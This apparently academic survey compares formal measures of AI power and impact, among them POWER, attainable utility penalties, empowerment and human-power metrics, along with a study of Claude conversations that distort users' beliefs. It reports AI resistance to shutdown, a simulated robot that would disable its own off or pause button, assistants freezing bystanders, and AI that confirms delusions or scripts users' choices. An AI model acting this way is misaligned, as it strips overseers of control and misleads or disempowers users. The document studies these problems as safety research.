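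POWER is therefore a measure of power-to. Turner and colleagues note that philosophers define power in many ways, and they adopt the "dispositional" view, citing a 2019 book by Sattarov. Their definition doesn't use the affecting analysis. Sattarov's wording, as Turner quotes it elsewhere, covers only relevant social, political or moral outcomes, whereas POWER counts every state, so a castaway can have plenty of it. Turner and colleagues do give one example involving force, that of a physically restrained person who has little power. But they describe only that person's loss of power, and whoever did the restraining need not have gained any.

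Turner and colleagues also prove that in many environments most goals favour keeping options open. Suppose a robot can either let its designers switch it off or stay on and settle in one of two rooms. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three final states. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, and one of the rooms has it in the other four, so a robot that gives enough weight to the distant future does best by staying on in those four. The researchers conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any others around them.

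In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the proofs give this conjecture little support. In the proofs' sense, an AI seeks power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. But the argument for catastrophe that Thorstad examines, from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, has a premise about AIs that seek power *over humans*. The theorems are about power-to, so a defender needs a further reason to think that an AI with more power-to will have more power-over. Pansardi's view that power-to involves power-over does not seem to provide one, because it concerns power-to in society, and a robot that learns to climb stairs can do more than before without getting anybody to do or undergo anything.

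Thorstad also questions the counting behind the theorems. Suppose the designers replace the single "off" state with a huge network of harmless states, where the AI counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting, most goals would now favour entering the network. One could avoid this result by arguing that these states are really alike and that a sophisticated AI would treat them as one. But then we could no longer infer which side an AI is likely to choose from the number of states on each side, so the argument that most AIs would resist shutdown would fail too.

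### When one side gains and the other loses

Even if AIs seek power, penalizing their gains protects people only to the extent that those gains come with losses for people. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco [Jacob Stavrianos] and TurnTrout, 2021) examines this link. It defines a player's POWER as the highest reward the player could expect, averaged over possible goals, if everyone else kept to their present strategies.

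In a *constant-sum* game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player can do better only if others do worse. Stavrianos proves that the players' POWER in such a game adds up to at least that total. The two sums are equal only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

A coin game shows why the sum can be higher. An AI and a human each put down a coin. The AI wins a point if the coins match, and the human wins it if they differ. Suppose both always play heads. The AI can win every time by continuing to play heads, and the human could win every time by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1, although only one of them can win the point. If both play at random, neither can expect more than half a point, and their POWER adds up to 1.

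This gives defenders of AUP one case in which the argument fully holds. Suppose an AI and one human move between two situations that have the same total and are both at equilibrium. The human then loses whatever the AI gains, so penalizing the AI's gains prevents an equal loss to the human.

Away from equilibrium, the AI can reduce the human's POWER without increasing its own. If the AI in the coin game starts playing at random while the human still plays heads, the human's POWER falls from 1 to 1/2, because the human can now win no more than half the time with any strategy. The AI's POWER stays at 1, since it depends only on what the human does.

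Adding a third player causes another difficulty. Suppose an AI and two people each hold 4 of a total of 12, and the AI acts so that one person ends up with 7 and the other with 1. The game is still constant-sum and the players may still be at equilibrium, but a penalty on changes in the AI's share would be zero because the AI still has 4.

At the opposite extreme, players may all want the same thing. Stavrianos suspects that each player could then have as much power as if all the others obeyed that player. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a similar example. Some friends ordering a pizza all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Tarsney defines power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes, so each friend has absolute power over the pizza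 without reducing anyone else's power.

Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous once people want different things and won't defer to one another, because I can secure my outcome only if you can't prevent it. But Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power for itself would also seek to disempower others, which the defence of AUP needs to answer.

### A human and an AI in a maze

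Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, measured the link in a simulation. They put a "human" and an "AI" in a maze of 31 squares and gave them unrelated random goals. Each goal assigned a reward to every combination of the two positions, so the AI's movements could affect the human's reward even when the two could pass through each other. The human learned to pursue each goal before the AI had learned anything, and its behaviour then stayed fixed while the AI learned the best response to it.

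Harris and simonsdsuo calculated each side's POWER for every pair of positions and then the correlation between the two. A correlation of −1 would mean that the human's POWER always fell in proportion as the AI's rose, and 0 would mean that they had no such relation. They did this for short-sighted players (γ = 0.1) and far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99):

| | Players can pass through each other | Players can block each other |
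|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so the human tended to have less power where the AI had more, even though their goals were unrelated. One comparison between short-sighted players kept the human in the same place and changed only the AI's position. The human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction, where it could move in more directions.

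Blocking brought the interests of short-sighted players slightly closer together, because both did worse on adjacent squares. It pushed the interests of far-sighted players further apart. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to shut off the exit, presumably because a trapped human could not get in its way. This supports the defender of AUP, since a penalty on the AI's gains would discourage it from moving there.

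However, the correlations are too weak to support the whole argument. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. That share is about 20 per cent for −0.45 and about 10 per cent for −0.32, so a straight-line relation with the AI's POWER leaves most of the variation in the human's POWER unexplained. A designer who monitored only the AI's POWER would have a poor idea of the human's.

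The experiment's design may also exaggerate the conflict. The random goals made the AI's exact position matter as much to the human as the human's own, whereas most people don't mind where in a room a robot stands. The human also could not adapt to the AI, so the human's POWER measured how well old habits worked in new conditions. A real person who kept finding the corridor blocked would try to leave earlier.

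An earlier experiment in the same series, on an open grid of nine squares, varied how similar the goals were. When the goals were unrelated, the correlation between the two sides' POWER was about −0.5. It rose to zero when the goals had a correlation of about 0.2. When the goals were identical, the two sides' POWER was identical too. The human was then better off with the AI in the central square (0.921) than with the human there and the AI in a corner (0.914), so limiting the AI's ability would have made that human worse off.

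### Harms without gains and gains without harms

The conjecture is about harm that an AI does as a means to power. Turner considered an event that damages human minds so badly that people can no longer get what they want, while AIs can do as much as before. He answered that, realistically, an AI would have an incentive to take control from people only if doing so gave it more power to achieve its own goal. That may be true of deliberate harm, but an AI can also do harm as a by-product. An AI that earns reward for every hour of video people watch might ruin their concentration by doing its job well, with little effect on what else it could do.

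Turner acknowledged some exceptions. An AI might have a goal that values harming people for its own sake, or it might mismanage a power grid and set off a nuclear war. A war would greatly change what the AI could do, so AUP could penalize the second case, but only if the AI predicted the war, and an AI that mismanages a power grid probably wouldn't.

The conjecture also doesn't cover harms that fall well short of catastrophe. A hospital's scheduling system that always puts the same three patients last keeps its full ability to schedule operations. Keeping the resident locked in her bedroom likewise changes the robot's ability little, since it can let her out at any time. POWER would detect these harms no better than AUP. Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards range from 0 to 1 and an agent can reliably move between two states in one step each way, its POWER in them differs by at most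 1 − γ, which is 0.004 when γ is 0.996. Critics have also found that an AI can evade the penalty through other agents.

AUP can also penalize an AI for helping people. If the robot in the flat repairs a broken lift that it shares with the resident, they can both do more, and AUP penalizes the robot for the increase in its own ability. The penalty would be even larger for giving her control over it. Suppose the robot could fit a switch that lets her stop it at any time, and that this would cut its attainable value from 10 to 6 for each of its three auxiliary goals. The penalty divided by the scale would be 12/30, or 0.4, three times the figure for taking her key card. A defender can accept these penalties and say that an AI that helps too little is safer than one that takes too much. But the switch is a safety measure, and a formula meant to keep people in control should not discourage it.

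### What Turner and others have said since

Turner's 2022 dissertation extended the power-seeking theorems from optimal policies to many other ways of making decisions. In the abstract, Turner concludes that most of an agent's possible goals conflict with ours, so it would very probably resist correction. Turner has since become more critical of this approach and now considers it misleading to think about AI safety in terms of optimal policies. According to a notice on Turner's website, at the head of the post by Stavrianos, it is a misconception to treat reward functions as "specifying goals." On this later view, reward changes an AI during training, and the resulting AI need not try to maximize it.

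If this is correct, it weakens the third and fourth steps of the defence as well as the first. An AI trained with AUP's penalty might learn to avoid gaining power, or it might learn something narrower that scored just as well in training, such as leaving key cards alone.

Turner still worries about power-seeking, but now for a different reason. Many useful tasks involve acquiring some kind of power, so training an AI to complete them also reinforces whatever in it led to seeking power. Turner thinks there is a decent chance that such an AI would come to want power for itself. This argument depends on how training works, not on what proportion of possible goals favour staying switched on.

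Tarsney still defends a limited version of the older claim. In Tarsney's sense, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Like POWER, this definition is a form of the outcome analysis and does not mention other people. But Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

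Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, an AI can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one of them to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. If the AI's goal is to avoid one bad outcome, it succeeds for certain in A and with probability 5/6 in B. If its goal is to get one good outcome, it succeeds with probability 1/3 in A and 1/2 in B. Whether a move from A to B is a gain in power therefore depends on the goal. A penalty on gains alone would not apply to the move if the designers had chosen only goals of avoiding an outcome.

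This problem shrinks as an AI approaches absolute power, because an agent that can bring about nearly any outcome is well placed to achieve nearly any goal. A measure using almost any set of auxiliary goals would detect an AI that was about to take control of everything, provided the AI could estimate its own prospects correctly. The choice of goals matters far more when an AI is about to gain a little power over a few people.

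## Measures that put the affected person in the formula

A penalty on an AI's own gains does not deter a robot that gains nothing by locking a resident in her bedroom. Designers can instead score what happens to the resident, but they have to decide what about her to score. Researchers have written formulas for what another person does, how well things go for them and what they are able to do. An action can change one of these without changing the others. If the resident means to spend the day in bed with a book, locking her door takes away her ability to leave but changes neither what she does nor how much she enjoys the day.

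### What another agent does

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a formula for one agent's influence on what others do. They wanted artificial agents to learn to cooperate, so they added this influence to the reward the agents earned in a game:

reward = α × game reward + β × c

c = the sum, over all other agents, of D( p(b | a, s) ‖ p(b | s) )

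Here a is the first agent's action, b is the other agent's next action, and s is the situation the other agent sees. The term p(b | a, s) gives the probabilities of the other agent's possible responses to a. The term p(b | s) averages those probabilities over all the actions the first agent might have taken, weighted by how likely each one was. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero if they are the same.

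This is close to Dahl's subtraction, but the baseline is different. Take the manager whose employee stays late with probability 0.8 if she asks and 0.3 if she doesn't, so that Dahl's M is 0.5. If she asks on half of all evenings, he stays with an average probability of 0.55. On an evening when she asks, her influence is:

0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.55) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

On an evening when she says nothing, her influence is about 0.18, because her silence makes him more likely than usual to go home. If she asked every evening, the average would rise to 0.8 and her influence would be zero, though M would still be 0.5. The measures differ because Dahl compares her request with silence, whereas Jaques and colleagues compare it with her usual behaviour. A standing order therefore has no influence in their sense, even if people always follow it.

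Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games in which agents collect apples. Each agent can gain in the short run by being selfish, but all of them do better if they cooperate. Groups with the influence reward collected more in total than groups without it. In one game, a rewarded agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple. A second agent, which could see the first but not the apple, could then tell from the first agent's movements that an apple was nearby.

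An agent can also earn such a reward without signalling. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way, presumably including by standing in its path. They expected messages to be safer, because a listener rewarded only by the game has no reason to act on a useless message. That seems right for a listener who has learned which messages to trust, but a new sender who lies can still influence that listener for a while.

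A designer could make β negative and use the formula as an impact penalty. The robot in the flat would then lose reward for talking the resident into staying indoors. AUP would penalize this only if it changed what the robot could achieve. But with the negative β, the robot would also lose reward for warning her about a fire, and it would lose nothing for locking her in while she reads.

### How well things go for others

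Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues score other people's welfare. When their AI finishes its task, it receives an extra reward:

extra reward = γ × α₂ × the sum, over all value functions V, of P(V) × V(final state)

A value function V estimates how much reward somebody will collect from a given state onward. The AI may not know who will use the environment next or what their goals will be, so it considers several value functions and weights each by its probability, P(V). α₂ is a "caring coefficient", and an AI whose α₂ is zero ignores everyone else.

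One experiment used a version of the formula for agents that act at the same time. Two simulated agents each had to build a box, and both needed the only key to the factory. The first agent's behaviour depended on how much weight it gave to the second:

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
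| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With a very low weight on the second agent's points, the first agent did not return the key and the second never finished. Returning the key lost the first agent 1 point and saved the second 90, so it was worth doing at any weight above 1/90. At weights above 1, the first agent waited and let the second use the key first. This moved 8 points from the first agent to the second without improving the total, so most of the benefit in this example came from giving the second agent's points a small weight.

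Whether the formula protects the resident depends on which value functions the designers include. If they include only her plan to read in bed, locking the door doesn't reduce the robot's reward. A robot that locked her in and then brought her better books and meals than she could find for herself might earn extra reward. But the designers could also include value functions for other things she might have wanted to do that day, such as having lunch in the garden. The sum would then reflect how well she could achieve a range of goals, which is much closer to measuring her ability than her welfare.

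### What a person is able to do

In 2020, Turner proposed a condition called *non-obstruction*, which applies the idea of attainable utility to a human. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals if turning it on leaves the human no worse placed to achieve any of them:

V(P, AI on) ≥ V(P, AI off), for every goal P in the set

V is how well the human would do at goal P, given how they would actually pursue it and how the AI would behave. Turner allowed for a tiny loss, since almost anything an AI does will make some goal slightly harder. He meant the condition as a way to think about what people want from a controllable AI, not as a rule for an AI to compute.

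The robot and the resident look very different from this side. Suppose the resident has two possible goals, lunch in the garden and a morning's reading in her bedroom, and her attainable value for each is 10. If the robot locks her in, reading stays at 10 but lunch falls to 2, because the best she can do is eat by an open window. Putting these values into AUP's formula in place of the robot's gives:

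Penalty / Scale = (|2 − 10| + |10 − 10|) / (10 + 10) = 8/20 = 0.4

With the robot's own values in the formula, locking her in carried no penalty, and taking her key card carried only 0.13.

But this formula, like Overman and Bayati's, also penalizes the robot for letting her out. Doing so raises her attainable values from 2 and 10 to 10 and 10, so the penalty is 8/12, or 0.67, which is more than the penalty for locking her in. AUP's reason for counting a robot's gains doesn't apply to the resident, at least while nobody else loses from her gains. A formula that measures effects on her should count only losses, as non-obstruction does.

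This calculation shows how the two analyses of power can be combined. As in the affecting analysis, the formula counts only the difference the AI makes to another person, but it measures that difference in her ability to bring about outcomes, which is the outcome analysis's notion of power. AUP measures the same ability in the AI itself, while the influence reward measures what another agent does. Someone who designs an impact measure around power-to therefore still has to decide, as a separate choice, whose power-to it should measure.

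### Increasing people's control

If designers can measure a person's ability, they can also reward an AI for increasing it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, did this with *empowerment*, a measure from information theory:

empowerment = the maximum, over ways of choosing actions, of I(actions; final state)

I is *mutual information*, which in this case is how much someone would learn about the final state by finding out which actions the person took. If every action leads to the same place, it is zero. If the world is predictable, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states that the person can reach in a given time. Suppose the resident can get to 4 spots in her bedroom, or to 16 spots if the door is open. Unlocking the door raises her empowerment from log₂ 4 = 2 bits to log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The AI's total reward is then:

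reward = ordinary reward + weight × the human's empowerment

The empowerment method doesn't require the AI to know what the human wants. Du and colleagues compared it with assistants that tried to infer the human's goal. In their test, heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated human on a grid, and the assistant could move them. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time. Goal inference also always succeeded, and in fewer steps, when there were only two candidate goals and one was correct. When the correct goal was not among the candidates, goal inference succeeded in 92 per cent of trials with the human in a corner and 55 per cent with the human in the centre. It failed by pushing a block onto the square the human was trying to reach.

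Du and colleagues also recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which players try to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override their controls. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one that had an empowerment bonus, mainly because the second copilot kept the craft stable. This is limited evidence about human control. To speed up the computation, Du and colleagues replaced empowerment with the spread of places the lander might end up. Because the player and copilot steered the same lander, the bonus didn't separate what the player could do from what the two could do together. Players rated their control somewhat higher with the bonus, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

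When the empowerment bonus was too large, the copilot hovered and would not let the player land, because a craft in the air can still go almost anywhere and landing uses up its options. People want abilities partly to use them, and using them often means giving up alternatives. A person who marries or sells a house has fewer options afterwards, but an assistant that prevented such choices would not be serving them.

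### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, went back to goals. For them, a goal is any event a person might want to bring about, and V is the probability that the person would succeed. They define a person's power as:

W = log₂ of the sum, over all goals, of V^ζ

They set ζ to 2, which favours reliable control. Suppose the goals are for the resident to be in the bedroom, the kitchen, the garden or the street at noon. If she can choose any of the four, W = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she is locked in the bedroom, she can achieve only the first, so W = log₂ 1 = 0. If the door jams half the time, she can be sure of the bedroom but has a 1/2 chance of each of the others, so W = log₂(1 + 3 × 1/4), or about 0.81 bits.

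The metric also accounts for human error. Empowerment always rises when someone gets another distinct option, but people choose badly when they have too many. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is how reliably the person picks the right one and ζ is how strongly the metric favors reliable success. When β and ζ are both 2, the best number is about six.

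A robot that has locked the door but would open it on request is a harder case, because what the resident can do depends on what the robot would do. Heitzig and Potham have the robot assume that people plan for the worst action it has not promised to avoid. The resident will therefore not plan on lunch in the garden unless the robot has promised to open the door, and the robot can raise her measured power by promising to. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not because it is realistic. It also brings their metric closer than the others to capturing John Stuart Mill's power over his wife. If she plans around the possibility that he will refuse, she has less power than a woman who needs nobody's permission, even if he would never refuse.

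In a small simulation, a robot using the metric learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of the human's way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham also analyzed how such a robot would behave in other situations, and some of the results are less reassuring. It would generally disable a button that destroyed it, since it could not help anyone afterwards, and it might disable its pause button too if it judged itself helpful enough. A robot that maximizes human power may take away people's off-switch because it expects them to lose ability without its help, whereas AUP discourages a robot from giving people an off-switch because the robot itself would lose ability. But the robot that maximizes human power could be wrong about how useful it is, in which case people would need the switch.

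### Which goals to include

All these ability measures require a judgment about which outcomes are worth being able to bring about. A prisoner with a television that receives 1,000 channels can put his cell into 1,000 distinguishable states, which gives him about 10 bits of empowerment. A free person without a television who could walk to any of 250 places has only about 8 bits. Designers can avoid ranking the prisoner higher by ignoring what is on the screen, but then they are deciding what matters to people, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

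One reply is to draw the goals from what people are known to want. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving them from what language models know about human goals in general, without data about any particular person. That would probably rank leaving a cell above changing channels. Another reply is to watch what the person is doing. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes a method that learns which states a person may be trying to reach, given their current action, and increases their influence over those states. It scales to harder versions of the block-moving test and to a cooking game. But this measure depends more on what the person is currently doing, so it may do little for someone who has stopped trying the door because it is always locked.

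Turner's condition lets designers choose the set of goals, and they ought to leave some out, since few people would object to an AI that obstructed a torturer. But a broad set makes non-obstruction very strict, because an AI may not sacrifice any goal in the set for another. Suppose a woman is unsure whether to become a surgeon or a violinist, and an AI could tell her about a school that would make her a far better violinist and only a slightly worse surgeon. If hearing about the school would reduce her attainable value for surgery at all, strict non-obstruction forbids the AI to mention it. Allowing a loss of, say, 2 per cent on each goal would solve this case, but not every case where a large gain on one goal requires a larger loss than that on another.

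The comparison with the AI switched off can also mislead. If a second, hostile AI would otherwise have killed everyone, an AI that killed them first would count as non-obstructive.

### Helping one person at another's expense

The measures so far mostly concern an AI and one other person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. They trained an assistant to help a user on a small grid and then measured what happened to the empowerment of a second person whom the assistant had no instructions to help:

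disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

The reference assistant acted at random. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and counted how often the bystander lost empowerment. They compared an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment with one that inferred the user's goal and pursued it:

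| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In others it froze the bystander whenever the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random when it calculated what the user could do, so it had less reason to freeze anyone. If that is right, the low figure of 27 per cent is due more to how the assistant made predictions than to any weight its objective gave the bystander.

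Using a random assistant as the baseline affects these rates. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner from the start, and the trained assistant leaves it there because moving it wouldn't help the user. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, so Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment by omission. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander has lost nothing. The assistant may still be at fault for leaving the bystander trapped, but that is different from trapping them.

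Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective and tested the change in 110 layouts. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The new objective weighted the two people equally, and Yang and colleagues point out that no weighting is obviously correct.

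Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show that an AI's behavior depends heavily on how much weight it gives each person. In one example, the shortest path to an exit crosses somebody's garden. An AI that gives the owner no weight walks through the garden, and one that gives the owner the same weight as itself goes around. If the owner's weight is ten times higher, the AI builds a fence, even though this is much worse for the AI itself, and the fence forces a third person to take the long way too. The method of combining people's welfare also matters. When several agents want to play with the same doll, an AI that maximizes their average welfare leaves it near most of them. An AI that maximizes the welfare of the worst-off agent moves the doll closer to the one who is furthest away, and an AI that only avoids making anyone worse off leaves it where it was.

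Heitzig and Potham's way of combining people's power protects those with the least. Apart from an adjustment for changes over time, their robot tries to minimize the sum of 2^(−W) over all people, where W is a person's power in bits. Someone with one bit of power, which is a choice between two things, contributes 1/2. Taking that choice away raises their contribution, and so the sum, by 1/2. Giving more power to any one other person who already has at least one bit can't offset this increase, because that person contributes at most 1/2 and their contribution can never fall to zero.

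The protection is weaker for anyone with more than one choice left. Suppose the resident has four options and a neighbour has two. Cutting the resident's options to two raises her contribution from 1/4 to 1/2, and increasing the neighbour's to eight lowers his from 1/2 to 1/8. The sum falls from 3/4 to 5/8, so the robot would make both changes. That may be a fair redistribution if the options are parking spaces. But if the resident loses the garden and the street, she could reasonably complain that the neighbour's gains don't compensate her.

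### When the person changes

An AI can also change which option someone chooses while leaving all their options open. Ability measures have an advantage over welfare measures when an AI uses persuasion. If the robot persuades the resident to enjoy captivity, her welfare may recover, but she still cannot get to the garden.

These measures do less well if the door is open but the robot has talked her out of using it. Turner replies that V depends on what she would really do with the AI around. Suppose a shopper asks an AI which shoes to buy and would end up with blue ones whatever colour she had first wanted. Her attainable value for red shoes has then fallen, although the shop has plenty of them, so the AI has obstructed her. In a comment on *Attainable Utility Theory*, Turner also imagined losing the capacity to want things. Good things might still happen, but one's own actions would be less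 likely to bring them about. Treating motivation as part of ability is plausible, but it requires predicting what a person would have done with wants they never had. Heitzig and Potham's robot might deliberately give people false beliefs about one another if that helped those people achieve more of their goals.

A study of real conversations took a different approach. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts seldom reveal what someone's values are, so the study mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion. A version of Claude rated each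 conversation on a four-point scale from none to severe. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives these rates for the severe cases:

| What the conversation might distort | What counts as severe | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
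| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, with each kind appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Potential was also higher when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to the AI, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority.

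The rates of severe cases are approximate. The automatic ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-point scale a moderate case could still be rated severe. Because severe cases are so rare, a few such mistakes could change the rates substantially.

Sharma and colleagues say that their definition concerns "outcomes, not capacities", unlike the ability measures. Someone who asks Claude to write every message to her boyfriend can still write her own, so her power-to may be intact, but the messages she sends may not express what she thinks. In 0.018 per cent of the conversations studied, users seemed to have acted against their own values, and some who had sent messages drafted by Claude said afterwards that "it wasn't me". In 0.048 per cent, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed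 conspirators as a result. These figures are probably too low, since many people who regret a message won't go back and tell the AI.

Most of these users asked Claude what to say or whether they were in the right, and it told them. They were not resisting anything. On Hobbes's definition, Claude adds to a user's power when it gives her the message she asked for, because she has obtained an apparent good. A defender of the affecting analysis would instead look at what the exchange did to her. Lukes's early account fits these cases particularly well because it allows that power may leave people with no grievance.

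Users' ratings show why a grievance is an unreliable guide. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received higher approval than average. Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts in ways that weren't their own, but it stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Developers often train assistants partly on ratings like these, so they may be rewarding the conversations that an impact measure ought to penalize.
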